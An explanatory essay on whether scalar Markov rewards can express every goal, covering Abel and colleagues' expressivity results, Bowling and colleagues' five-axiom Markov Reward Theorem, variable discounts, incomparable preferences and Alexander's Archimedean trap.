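The owner can still get acceptable behavior from the robot. A reward of 1 for opening the front door and for shutting the back door, and 0 otherwise, makes policy 12 the only optimal one. Rewards can single out any one policy in this way, if we ignore states that the policy never reaches. But the owner cannot convey that policy 21 would have been just as good, and this can matter. If the front door jams shut, a robot with this reward still shuts the back door, because that action is still rewarded, and the house ends up with both doors shut.

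The trick also requires Alice to know an acceptable policy beforehand. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* objects on similar grounds to defining goals by behaviour. If the goal is already a policy, the only computation left for the agent is to carry out or restate that policy, and intelligence surely involves more than that. The paper instead defines a goal as a preference over histories, which does not specify how to bring them about.

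### Policies for places the agent never reaches

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. The state is the robot's position, so the reward for a move to the left can't depend on whether the previous move was also to the left. No Markov reward puts exactly these four policies above all others.

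A less interesting part of the difficulty is that a policy specifies an action for every square, including squares the robot never enters. If the robot always starts in the same square and moves without error, "always left" keeps it in one row. Changing the policy's actions in other rows then doesn't affect how the robot moves, so the changed policy has the same value, even though it is no longer one of the four.

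Abel and colleagues isolate this effect in a second two-state environment. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. The agent never reaches the second state, so no reward can rank this policy above the one that takes action 2 in both states.

This is a weaker objection to reward than the doors example. The two policies lead to exactly the same experience, so Alice has no obvious reason to care which one Bob has. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such preferences by assumption, since it compares policies only by the histories they produce.

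If we compare policies in that way, rewards can express the direction task for a robot with a fixed starting square. A reward of 1 for each move that continues in a straight line from the start, and 0 for any other move, makes the four straight paths the only optimal ones. This fails if the robot may start anywhere, because all four directions would have to be optimal in every square, which would make any zigzag optimal too.

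In a clearer grid example, a robot must go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Abel and colleagues point out that whether a clockwise move is right depends on whether the robot was already going clockwise. Both routes pass through every square of the ring, so unvisited squares don't cause the problem. A reward that made both directions optimal everywhere would also make it optimal to step back and forth between two squares.

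### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Alice would like to know whether a reward can express her task before she spends a month looking for one. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reward or correctly reports that none exists.

It uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, as F and B illustrated for the doors. The weight of each state and action is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes this action in this state. Alice can compute the weights from the environment, so only the rewards are unknown, and her requirements become linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints of this form, can then do the rest. For a set of acceptable policies, the steps are as follows:

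1. List the "fringe", which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the weights for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value and every fringe policy to be worth at least ε less.
4. Find the rewards, within some fixed range, that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

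In the door example, the fringe consists of policies 11 and 22. Each must be worth at least ε less than v, so V₁₁ + V₂₂ is at most 2v − 2ε. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ = 2v, so ε cannot be positive.

Step 3 ignores all unacceptable policies outside the fringe, which saves a lot of work. With ten states and four actions there are more than a million deterministic policies, but each has only 30 neighbours that differ from it in one state. Ignoring the rest is safe because, by a classical result about MDPs, changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its value. Since the fringe policies are worth less than the acceptable ones, a path of such changes that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, so some acceptable policy is optimal. A path from an unacceptable policy to that optimum must enter the acceptable set through the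 fringe, so the policy it started from is worth no more than a fringe policy, and therefore less than the acceptable ones.

By the same reasoning, if a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, Alice can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, passing only through acceptable policies. Policies 12 and 21 fail this test because they choose different actions in both states and the policies between them are unacceptable.

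The door example generalizes to any environment with at least two states and two actions. Alice can pick two policies that differ in exactly two states and declare all others unacceptable, and no Markov reward will express that task. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the theorem as true of every finite environment. That claim is stronger than the 2021 theorem and has at least one exception. If there is only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.

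A reward can sometimes express the looser version of the task even when none can express the strict one. Suppose the owner of the house wants at least one door open, so that only policy 22 is unacceptable. If 11, 12 and 21 all had value v, then by the equation 22 would have value v too, so the strict version fails. But a reward of 1 for each door left open gives policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 values of 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0 respectively, which puts all three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one. A robot that maximises this reward will always leave both doors open.

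The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes the task as Alice writes it down, which can be very long. For example, a complete ranking of the policies in the ten-state environment would have more than a million entries.

The result also requires rewards that can take infinitely many values. If Alice may use only the rewards 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward function satisfies a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this by translating a version of 3-SAT, a hard problem in logic, into such a list, with the reward of each end state standing for a true or false value.

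### One task in several environments

Alice may not know exactly which environment Bob will work in. She can put the constraints for several environments into one linear program and look for a single reward that expresses the task in all of them. Abel and colleagues show that such a reward may not exist, even if each environment separately has a reward that expresses the task.

In the example, the agent starts in s₀ and moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The task is to take action 1 in s₁ and action 2 in s₂. In environment X, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent that does the task ends up in s₁ and stays there. A reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ expresses the task. In environment Y, the effects of the actions are swapped, so the agent ends up staying in s₂ and the rewards must be swapped too. Therefore, no single reward for being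 in a state can express the task in both environments.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. The example supports this only for rewards that depend on the state alone. If rewards could also depend on the action, Alice could give a reward of 1 for action 1 in s₁ and for action 2 in s₂, and 0 otherwise, which would express the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards on states and actions fail in other cases.

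### How often a reward exists

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on 200 randomly generated sets of acceptable policies for each data point. The default environment had four states, three actions, randomly chosen transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied one feature at a time, such as the number of states, the discount factor or the number of acceptable policies.

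In nearly all cases, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. A clearly larger share of tasks was expressible in the looser version than in the strict one. Most strikingly, the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The condition on single changes makes this trend unsurprising. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, and only 8 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

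Abel and colleagues take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are more than "manufactured corner cases". They are right if any set of policies counts as a task. But a random set of policies is rarely something a person would ask for, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often a designer with a real purpose would run into the problem.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm designed. The agent moved on a four-by-three grid with one wall, a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. Next to the fire, both head in a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the return that follows each action in each state from experience. Abel and colleagues gave it 250 episodes of ten steps each and averaged the results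 over 50 runs.

With the designed reward, the learner quickly learned one of the two cautious policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close to them but did not quite match. The score measured closeness to the same policies the algorithm had designed the reward to produce, so this result doesn't make the designed reward better. Abel and colleagues also note that the two rewards convey different objectives and that the designed one already contains a lot of knowledge about what to do.

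### Adding the missing fact to the state

An obvious reply to the door example is that the robot's state leaves out something that matters. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the counterexample this way, using what *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes as a simple procedure for constructing a new state. Rewards with several components can also express more than a scalar Markov reward, but constructing a new state keeps the reward a single number.

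Adding the robot's last action to the state is enough for the door task. The reward is then 1 if the new action differs from the last one, and 0 if it is the same or if there was no earlier action. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving one door open and the other shut earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, whichever door is open. Treating both doors alike earns 0, and any other behaviour earns less than 9. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the current state and action.

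Bob needs to remember the last action as well as Alice. If only Alice remembered it, she could still reward Bob by the same rule, and the four original policies would have the right values. But if Bob saw only which door he was at, opening the front door would give him a reward of 1 on some visits and 0 on others, for no reason he could see. Learning methods such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which would no longer hold for his two states.

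Researchers had long been making this kind of repair. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) give an algorithm that converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable form, into an equivalent MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it. This reward is not Markov if the state records only current requests and deliveries. The paper also points out that the earlier conversions are done in advance and require complete knowledge of the environment and the reward. An agent that is still learning about both can't use them.

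A reward machine is a more recent tool for the same purpose. It has a finite number of internal states, changes state in response to events in the environment, and applies a reward function that depends on its current state. For the doors it would need three internal states: nothing done yet, last door opened and last door shut. An ordinary Markov reward is a machine with one internal state. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), such machines can give different rewards for the same transition after different histories, as long as a regular language can describe the histories, which means that a fixed, finite memory must be enough. They could not reward having opened doors exactly as often as shut them over an unlimited period, because that would need a count that can grow without limit.

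Even a finite memory can add many states and policies. Adding the last action to the state takes the door example from two states to five, and from 4 deterministic policies to 32. If a task depends on the last ten actions, there are 1,024 sequences to tell apart at each door.

The repair keeps the reward scalar, but its defenders must accept that a state good enough for prediction may not be good enough for stating a goal. "Front" and "back" were a Markov state for the robot's movements and were inadequate only because of what the owner wanted, so the designer cannot choose the states without considering the goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using their algorithm to detect when a state representation may be insufficient for a task. The theorem also applies to the enlarged environment, which has new policies and therefore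 new sets of policies that no Markov reward can express.

The door example refutes the claim that every task can be conveyed by some Markov reward on whatever states the designer has. This claim is narrower than Sutton's reward hypothesis, which the example does not refute. Abel and colleagues give three reasons for focusing on the narrower claim: the states are usually fixed before anyone writes a reward, Markov rewards are standard in the field, and a reward that depends on the full history may be too hard to learn from because the number of histories grows so fast. Five years later, Abel and Ho describe Markov reward as one of several languages for goals and attribute much of its appeal to how easily dynamic programming can use it.

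## Which preferences a scalar reward can represent

The door example gives one goal that no Markov reward can express on the given states, but it doesn't show which other goals have the same problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney) proves that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, a set of conditions for rational choice between gambles published in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

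### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define goals using preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. For example, the owner of the can-collecting robot might compare a guaranteed five cans with a 50% chance of twelve cans and a 50% chance of a flat battery. A ≽ B means that distribution A is at least as good as distribution B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good.

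The environment determines which histories each policy is likely to produce, but plays no part in the goal. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution over histories of length n is at least as good for every n beyond some point. A similar rule ranks policies by reward, using expected totals in place of preferences. The reward hypothesis then becomes the precise claim that, for every preference relation, some reward function and some discount rank the policies in the same way.

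This definition covers goals with or without a deadline, but it can leave two policies unranked. For example, if one policy's running total alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever and another's alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither stays ahead.

### The four vNM axioms

Suppose someone may receive an apple, a banana or some chocolate.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The person must prefer the apple, prefer the banana or find them equally good. "I can't compare them" is not an option.
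- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes apples more than bananas and bananas more than chocolate must like apples more than chocolate.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities. One coin pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. Another pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, however the two coins are weighted, as long as both have the same weight.
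- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If apples are best and chocolate is worst, there must be a probability of getting the apple, with chocolate otherwise, at which the person would just as soon have the banana.

Continuity lets us turn preferences into numbers. If the apple has a utility of 1, the chocolate has a utility of 0, and the break-even probability is 0.7, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses this construction to explain the vNM theorem: preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as much expected utility as B. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

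(Some preferences violate continuity because no finite amount of one good makes up for another, and constraints and attitudes to risk can violate independence.)

### A reward that needs the whole past

These four axioms already produce a reward. Let h be the history so far and t the next transition, which consists of an observation and an action. Define the reward for t as the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

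where h·t is the history h followed by t. If the empty history has a utility of 0, the rewards along any history add up to its utility, because all the intermediate terms cancel.

Suppose the owner of the two doors gives a utility of 1 to a two-step history that leaves one door open and the other shut, and 0 to every other history of one or two steps. Shutting the back door then earns 1 if the robot left the front door open and 0 if it left that door shut.

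This makes the reward hypothesis true for every goal that satisfies the vNM axioms, but it is nearly empty as a claim about reward. The "reward" is just the utility function split into per-step amounts, and it may depend on the entire history. With two observations and two actions, there are only four possible transitions but more than a million ten-step histories, and the vNM axioms allow each history to have a utility unrelated to the rest. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

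### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, the preferences have to treat a transition in the same way whatever accompanies it. Bowling and colleagues call their condition temporal γ-indifference. It puts the transition at the start of a history, not at the end. For each transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

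Each side is a gamble, and the fractions are probabilities. Let t be a day's wait, A a holiday and B no holiday, with γ(t) = 0.9, so that the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. The first gamble gives a 10/19 chance of a day's wait followed by a holiday, and otherwise no wait and no holiday. The second gives a 9/19 chance of an immediate holiday, and otherwise a day's wait followed by no holiday. The wait is equally likely in both gambles, so how pleasant it is doesn't affect the comparison. The axiom requires the person to find the two gambles equally good, which means that a 10/19 chance of the delayed holiday must be as good to them as a 9/19 chance of the immediate one.

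The reward follows in a few steps:

1. Replace each side with its expected utility and multiply by 1 + γ(t). This gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).
2. Rearrange to get u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Putting t first multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor.
3. It follows that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B). Since A and B could be anything, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) is the same for every history h. It depends only on t, so we can call it r(t).
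4. Therefore u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The last line has the same form as the equation for the return, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, except that the discount may depend on the transition. Applying it repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). In the example with four possible transitions, eight numbers, a reward and a discount for each transition, replace more than a million.

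Conversely, any utility function of this form satisfies all five axioms. The two directions together form the Markov Reward Theorem, which Bowling and colleagues have also formalised in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The preferences determine the reward function up to a positive multiple. Adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences, because they also compare histories of different lengths and a positive constant would favour the longer ones.

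The paper includes an algorithm that uses comparison queries to recover r and γ. For each transition t, it finds the utility of t alone and of t twice in a row. If these are 2 and 3.8, then γ(t) = 3.8/2 − 1 = 0.9. The formula is undefined when r(t) is 0, as it is for nearly every step in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. To find γ(t) in that case, one would have to put t before a history whose utility isn't 0.

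### What the two doors violate

The fifth axiom explains why the door task has no Markov reward. Let A be shutting the back door and B be opening it. If the robot has just opened the front door, the owner prefers A. This requires u(A) > u(B), by step 2 above and because γ(t) cannot be negative. If the robot has just shut the front door, the owner prefers B, which requires u(B) > u(A) and contradicts the first requirement.

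The owner's preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms, since a utility function over whole histories represents them. A scalar reward on the original states cannot represent them, because the past reverses the owner's preference between two futures, and a discount can shrink or remove a difference in utility but never change its sign. Adding the robot's last action to the state removes the conflict, because shutting the back door is then a different transition depending on what the robot did at the front door.

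Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much of the past the state must include in problems with a fixed end. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical state and the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and remains so after any further step that is the same for both. Under further conditions on the preferences, Haskell proves that this is the smallest addition to the physical state that makes a recursive, Bellman-like evaluation possible. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had grouped histories in a similar way and noted that there can be infinitely many groups even when the number of original states is finite. So the state can always be extended to include enough of the past, but the result may be little simpler than the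 full history.

### Discounts that vary

An MDP usually has one discount factor, whereas the theorem allows a different one for each transition. This lets the preferences determine the form of the objective. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximises total or average reward, and if it is always 0.9, the agent maximises ordinary discounted reward. A value of 0 at a transition ends the episode, because nothing after it counts.

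The idea of attaching the discount to transitions comes from *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016). In one example, an agent moves along a chain of three states with a reward of −1 per step, and stepping right from the last state takes it back to the first. Setting the discount to 0 on that step and 1 on all others makes each trip through the chain a separate episode, with a return of −3 if the agent always moves right. The agent continues without a restart, and the task needs no artificial final state. Attaching the discount to states would not work here, because if arriving in the first state ended the episode, an agent could also end it by stepping back from the second.

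Intermediate discounts can also be useful. In White's taxi example, turns carry an extra penalty, which doubles with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the lowest penalty and ignores which way it will then be facing. The total penalty for one trip is 8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, the taxi gives the rest of the trip enough weight to approach from a better direction, and the total falls to 7.7.

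Pitis argued that variable discounts are needed because some reasonable preferences fit no fixed discount. In one example, a walker on a cliff can follow a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but not climb back up. Following the high path for ever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping at once has a utility of 80, and walking one more step before jumping has a utility of 70. From the high path, jumping twice in a row has a utility of 70, and walking one more step before the two jumps has a utility of 60.

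With γ = 0.9, the extra step on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating that step forever is worth −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. By the same calculation, the high path has a reward of −3 per step and a total of −30. So the high path is worth 10 less than the middle path, although it was supposed to be worth 50 more. With these numbers, every other fixed γ gives the same gap of −10. But all the utilities are correct if a step on the high path has a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 25, and a step on the middle path has a discount of 0.875 and a reward of 0.

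Pitis derived such discounts from the vNM axioms and three more. The most important of these is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Pitis also showed that, for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives an ordinary MDP with the correct optimal policy and optimal values. In the cliff example, a fixed discount therefore does no harm to an agent that finds the best route. An agent too limited to find it may choose the worse of two inferior routes, which matters if every real agent is limited.

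Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then reduced the extra conditions to a single axiom, memorylessness: A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B. Its consequences are easy to see. Preferences about what follows t are the same with and without t in front, so the two sets of utilities can differ only in their zero point and unit. The shift in the zero point is the reward, and the change of unit is the multiplier on everything that follows. The same paper considers two stronger axioms, so that there is now a series of conditions with simpler and simpler utilities:

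| Condition added to the vNM axioms | What is enough to represent the preferences |
|---|---|
| none | a number for each history |
| memorylessness | a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition |
| temporal γ-indifference | a reward and a discount from 0 to 1 for each transition |
| additivity | a reward for each transition, with no discounting |
| path-obliviousness | a number for each state |

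Under additivity, an agent can optimise each part of a history without regard to the others. Path-obliviousness means that only the starting and final states matter, a reasonable assumption for chess but not for gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) can be any number that is at least 0. Strictly, the two are equivalent only if γ(t) is positive. When γ(t) is 0, all futures are equally good after t, but memorylessness requires the better of two futures to stay better after t. Compared with memorylessness, their axiom allows a multiplier of 0, which can end an episode, but excludes multipliers above 1.

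It is debatable whether a rational agent could have a multiplier above 1. An older argument in economics is that it could not, because if the agent could repeat the same transition before a valuable outcome, the utility would grow without limit. Pitis replies that many transitions cannot repeat, just as a chess player cannot make the same opening move three times in a row. In a quiz whose final round counts double, entering that round doubles the value of everything after it, and this happens only once. This seems a fair reply, though one could instead record the round in the state and double the later rewards.

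### The agent's goals and the designer's

So far the preferences have been about the agent's own observations, and the agent could compute its reward from what it sees. Bowling and colleagues call these subjective goals. In practice the preferences usually belong to a designer, like Alice in the door example, who may see things the agent does not. The theorem also applies to such objective goals, with the designer's observations in place of the agent's. If Alice's preferences over her own histories satisfy the five axioms, she can compute a reward and send it to Bob.

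The standard interface between agent and environment has room for only one number, so Alice can't send the discount as a second signal. Bowling and colleagues instead let her discount the rewards before she sends them. With a discount of 0.9, an event that earns 1 on the first step earns 0.9 on the second and about 0.35 on the eleventh. The rewards add up to the right total, but from Bob's point of view the signal is no longer a Markov reward, because the same observation and action earn less over time. The theorem guarantees that Alice can produce a signal that ranks policies as she does, but it doesn't address how easily Bob can learn from that signal.

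### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness has drawn the most direct criticism of any axiom as a condition on goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis their third dogma, though they admit that the name hardly fits because Sutton offered it as a hypothesis. They accept the five-axiom theorem but ask whether every goal should have to obey the axioms. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may not be comparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. Similarly, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply "greater".

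A small bonus can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose someone can't rank a career as a judge against a career as a nurse. If the person were indifferent between the two, an extra 100 euros a year for the judge would make them prefer that career. If the careers are incomparable, the person prefers the better-paid judge's post to the original one but still can't rank it against nursing. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give both judge's posts the same number as nursing, since neither is better or worse than nursing, but it must also give the better-paid post a higher number than the original.

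A person who tosses a coin between the two careers has chosen without finding either better. This is a problem for the argument that completeness holds because an agent must act in any case, and whatever it picks may as well count as its preference. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), Aumann argued that forcing people to decide when they can't violates their rationality, and even von Neumann and Morgenstern disputed the axiom's validity.

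If we drop completeness and keep the other axioms, the single utility number becomes a list of numbers, and one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every item and better on some. Drago and colleagues apply this to learning a reward from people's comparisons of trajectories. Their method lets a person judge one trajectory better than, worse than, equal to or incomparable with another. A driver might call two routes incomparable when one is faster and the other safer. Other methods commonly discard such cases as failures of judgement, although they contain information about where objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that some are failures, because a person may also be unable to decide when the question is ambiguous or the data are incomplete.

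Using several objectives instead of a single scalar reward has drawbacks. There is usually no single best behaviour, only a set of behaviours that no other behaviour beats on every objective. Learning also becomes harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss function, so training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance, since finding the smallest number that fits a given set of comparisons is NP-hard.

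One number per outcome can be enough for planning even when it cannot represent the preferences. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives each outcome a rank. Two outcomes with the same rank are equally good or incomparable, but incomparable outcomes can also have different ranks, so the preferences can't be recovered from the ranks. The ranks are still enough to construct a strategy of the kind the planner wants, and they take much less computation than lists of utilities.

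*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further. It points out that the preference data used to align AI systems generally force people to choose one of two answers, and concludes that the procedure is "flawed from the start". The first point is a good one, because a forced choice between incomparable options looks just like a real preference. The harm depends on how often people face such options, which the argument doesn't establish.

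*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* makes the milder recommendation that designers should know what they give up when they write a reward function, and should be open to other ways of describing goals. This seems right. A scalar reward will always produce a decision between justice and mercy, but the designer has to specify how much of one is worth a given amount of the other, and may have no answer.

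### Human irrationality

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the vNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is separate from the behaviour it leads to; for example, a chess player who blunders still wants to win.

This is a good answer for mistakes, but not for preferences that are themselves inconsistent. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days. Adding 100 days of waiting to both options reverses the preference, as opening or shutting the front door did. This violates the fifth axiom, and Bowling and colleagues say they don't address hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe such choices. If we call the reversal an error and ask what the person would want after reflection, the reward represents the corrected preferences, and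 somebody has to decide how to correct them.

An empirical review cited by Pitis found "little empirical support" for discounted utility as a description of how people behave. Pitis attributes people's departures from it to their limited rationality and defends discounting only as a standard for rational agents. Irrationality doesn't refute the theorem, which is about preferences that meet the axioms, but it does count against the broader claim that a reward can represent whatever people actually want.

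*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem within its own framework but distinguishes an organism's many practical goals, such as regulating its temperature or acidity, from the survival and replication they serve. It describes open-ended evolution as goal-directed in a different sense from the one the reward hypothesis was meant to capture.

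### Reward as a notation for preferences

Abel and Ho suggest thinking of reward as a notation for preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. It gets its meaning from rules for adding up rewards over time and over possible outcomes, and from a rule that connects the totals to a preference between policies. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same preference.

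Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but these can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a marathon runner gets an extra point for every improvement on the previous day's time. The best plan may then be to improve, slip back and improve again for ever. To leave the best behaviour unchanged, the extra reward must be the change in some quantity from one state to the next, so that slipping back loses the points gained by improving.

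Such a change preserves the meaning if, like Abel and Ho, we take the meaning to be preferences between policies. The Markov Reward Theorem starts from preferences over finite histories, and the change alters these, because the shaped reward raises the value of a history that ends with a faster time.

Abel and Ho also compare several languages for goals. Some of their entries are:

| Language | Supports dynamic programming | Can express |
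|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | yes | the baseline |
| Average reward | yes | more |
| Rewards with constraints | yes | more |
| Lexicographic preferences | no | more |
| Satisficing (aiming for good enough) | unknown | more |
| First-order logic | yes | the same |
| Temporal logic | yes | more, including patterns over time |

Most of the richer languages here still support dynamic programming, so greater expressive power doesn't necessarily rule out efficient planning. The comparison is coarse, though, because a "yes" doesn't show how much extra memory a temporal-logic goal typically needs in the state before dynamic programming can start. Also, average reward counts as more expressive than Markov reward only if the discount is fixed. Bowling and colleagues include average reward as the case where γ(t) is always 1.

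Abel and Ho also ask what would change if theorists started from preferences instead of reward. One question would then be how long it takes to write down a goal, which the five axioms don't cover.

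## Outcomes that no finite amount can offset

The continuity axiom fails for anyone who would refuse even the smallest chance of some disaster, no matter what they could gain. Alexander (2020) argued in *The Archimedean trap* that some tasks have such outcomes, that real-valued rewards cannot describe those tasks faithfully, and that traditional reinforcement learning will therefore probably not lead to artificial general intelligence. The mathematics is short and correct, but the conclusion about general intelligence is much harder to defend.

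### An endless ladder

Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number. For example, enough millimetres add up to more than the distance to the moon. Alexander generalises this property to things that cannot be added or multiplied, using only the idea that one thing can be significantly less than another.

For real numbers, fix a gap r > 0 and call x significantly less than y if x ≤ y − r. The generalised property is that if x₀, x₁, x₂, … is an infinite sequence in which each number is significantly less than the next, then every real number y is significantly less than some xᵢ. This holds because each number exceeds the previous one by at least r, so xᵢ is at least x₀ + i·r, which exceeds y + r once i is large enough.

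Suppose a task has an infinite sequence of outcomes, each significantly better than the one before, and another outcome y that is significantly better than all of them. Real-valued rewards cannot keep a gap of at least r > 0 between every two outcomes that differ significantly, because the rewards in the sequence would eventually exceed the reward for y, however large it was.

Scalar rewards can preserve the order of the outcomes. For example, rung i can have a reward of 1 − 2^(−i) and y a reward of 2. The rungs then get 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always rising but staying below 2. But rungs 10 and 11 differ by less than 0.0005, and rungs 20 and 21 by less than a two-millionth. Any other choice of rewards has the same problem, because numbers that keep rising below a fixed ceiling converge, so the differences between successive numbers shrink to zero.

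An agent that can pick any outcome with certainty needs only the order of the rewards. The gaps between them matter when outcomes are uncertain. With these rewards, a coin toss between rung 0 and y has an expected reward of 1, so it beats every rung of the ladder, although nobody chose that preference. Also, if each reward comes with random noise of standard deviation 1, an agent needs millions of trials to tell rungs 10 and 11 apart.

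Alexander leaves open what makes a difference significant, but gambles can make this precise. Suppose someone values every step up the ladder at least as much as the first, meaning that they find a coin toss between rungs i + 1 and 0 at least as good as one between rungs i and 1. Any utility function would have to rise at every step by at least as much as it does at the first, so no real number would be large enough for y. These preferences can satisfy every vNM axiom except continuity. The trap depends on the size of the steps as well as their number, because if the steps become less and less valuable, the same endless ladder can have a real-valued utility.

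### Songs, surgery and theories

In one of Alexander's examples, an agent plays a piano one key at a time. It can also stand and bow, and it then receives applause based on the beauty of its song. If there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and a masterpiece significantly more beautiful than all of them, real-valued applause cannot reflect all these differences in beauty.

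Wirth and colleagues, in a 2017 survey that Alexander quotes, write that in cancer treatment "the death of a patient should be avoided at any cost". They add that an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite number. Suppose a robot surgeon could make an endless series of errors, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If the penalty for each error were larger than the last by a fixed amount, the penalty for a single error would eventually exceed the penalty for death.

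Nobody has shown that either ladder exists, so Alexander offers a mathematical task to readers who doubt them. The agent types up a theory and receives a reward for the theory's logical strength. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, by a theorem of Gödel's, so adding the statement that it is consistent produces a stronger theory. One can repeat this step forever. Adding to Peano arithmetic the statement that all these theories together are consistent then produces a theory stronger than every one of them. Since no program can judge the strength of an arbitrary theory, Alexander has the agent attach a consistency proof in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. He responds to the complaint that the task is contrived by arguing that the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable also relies on contrived programs, and that a general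 agent should at least be able to attempt the task.

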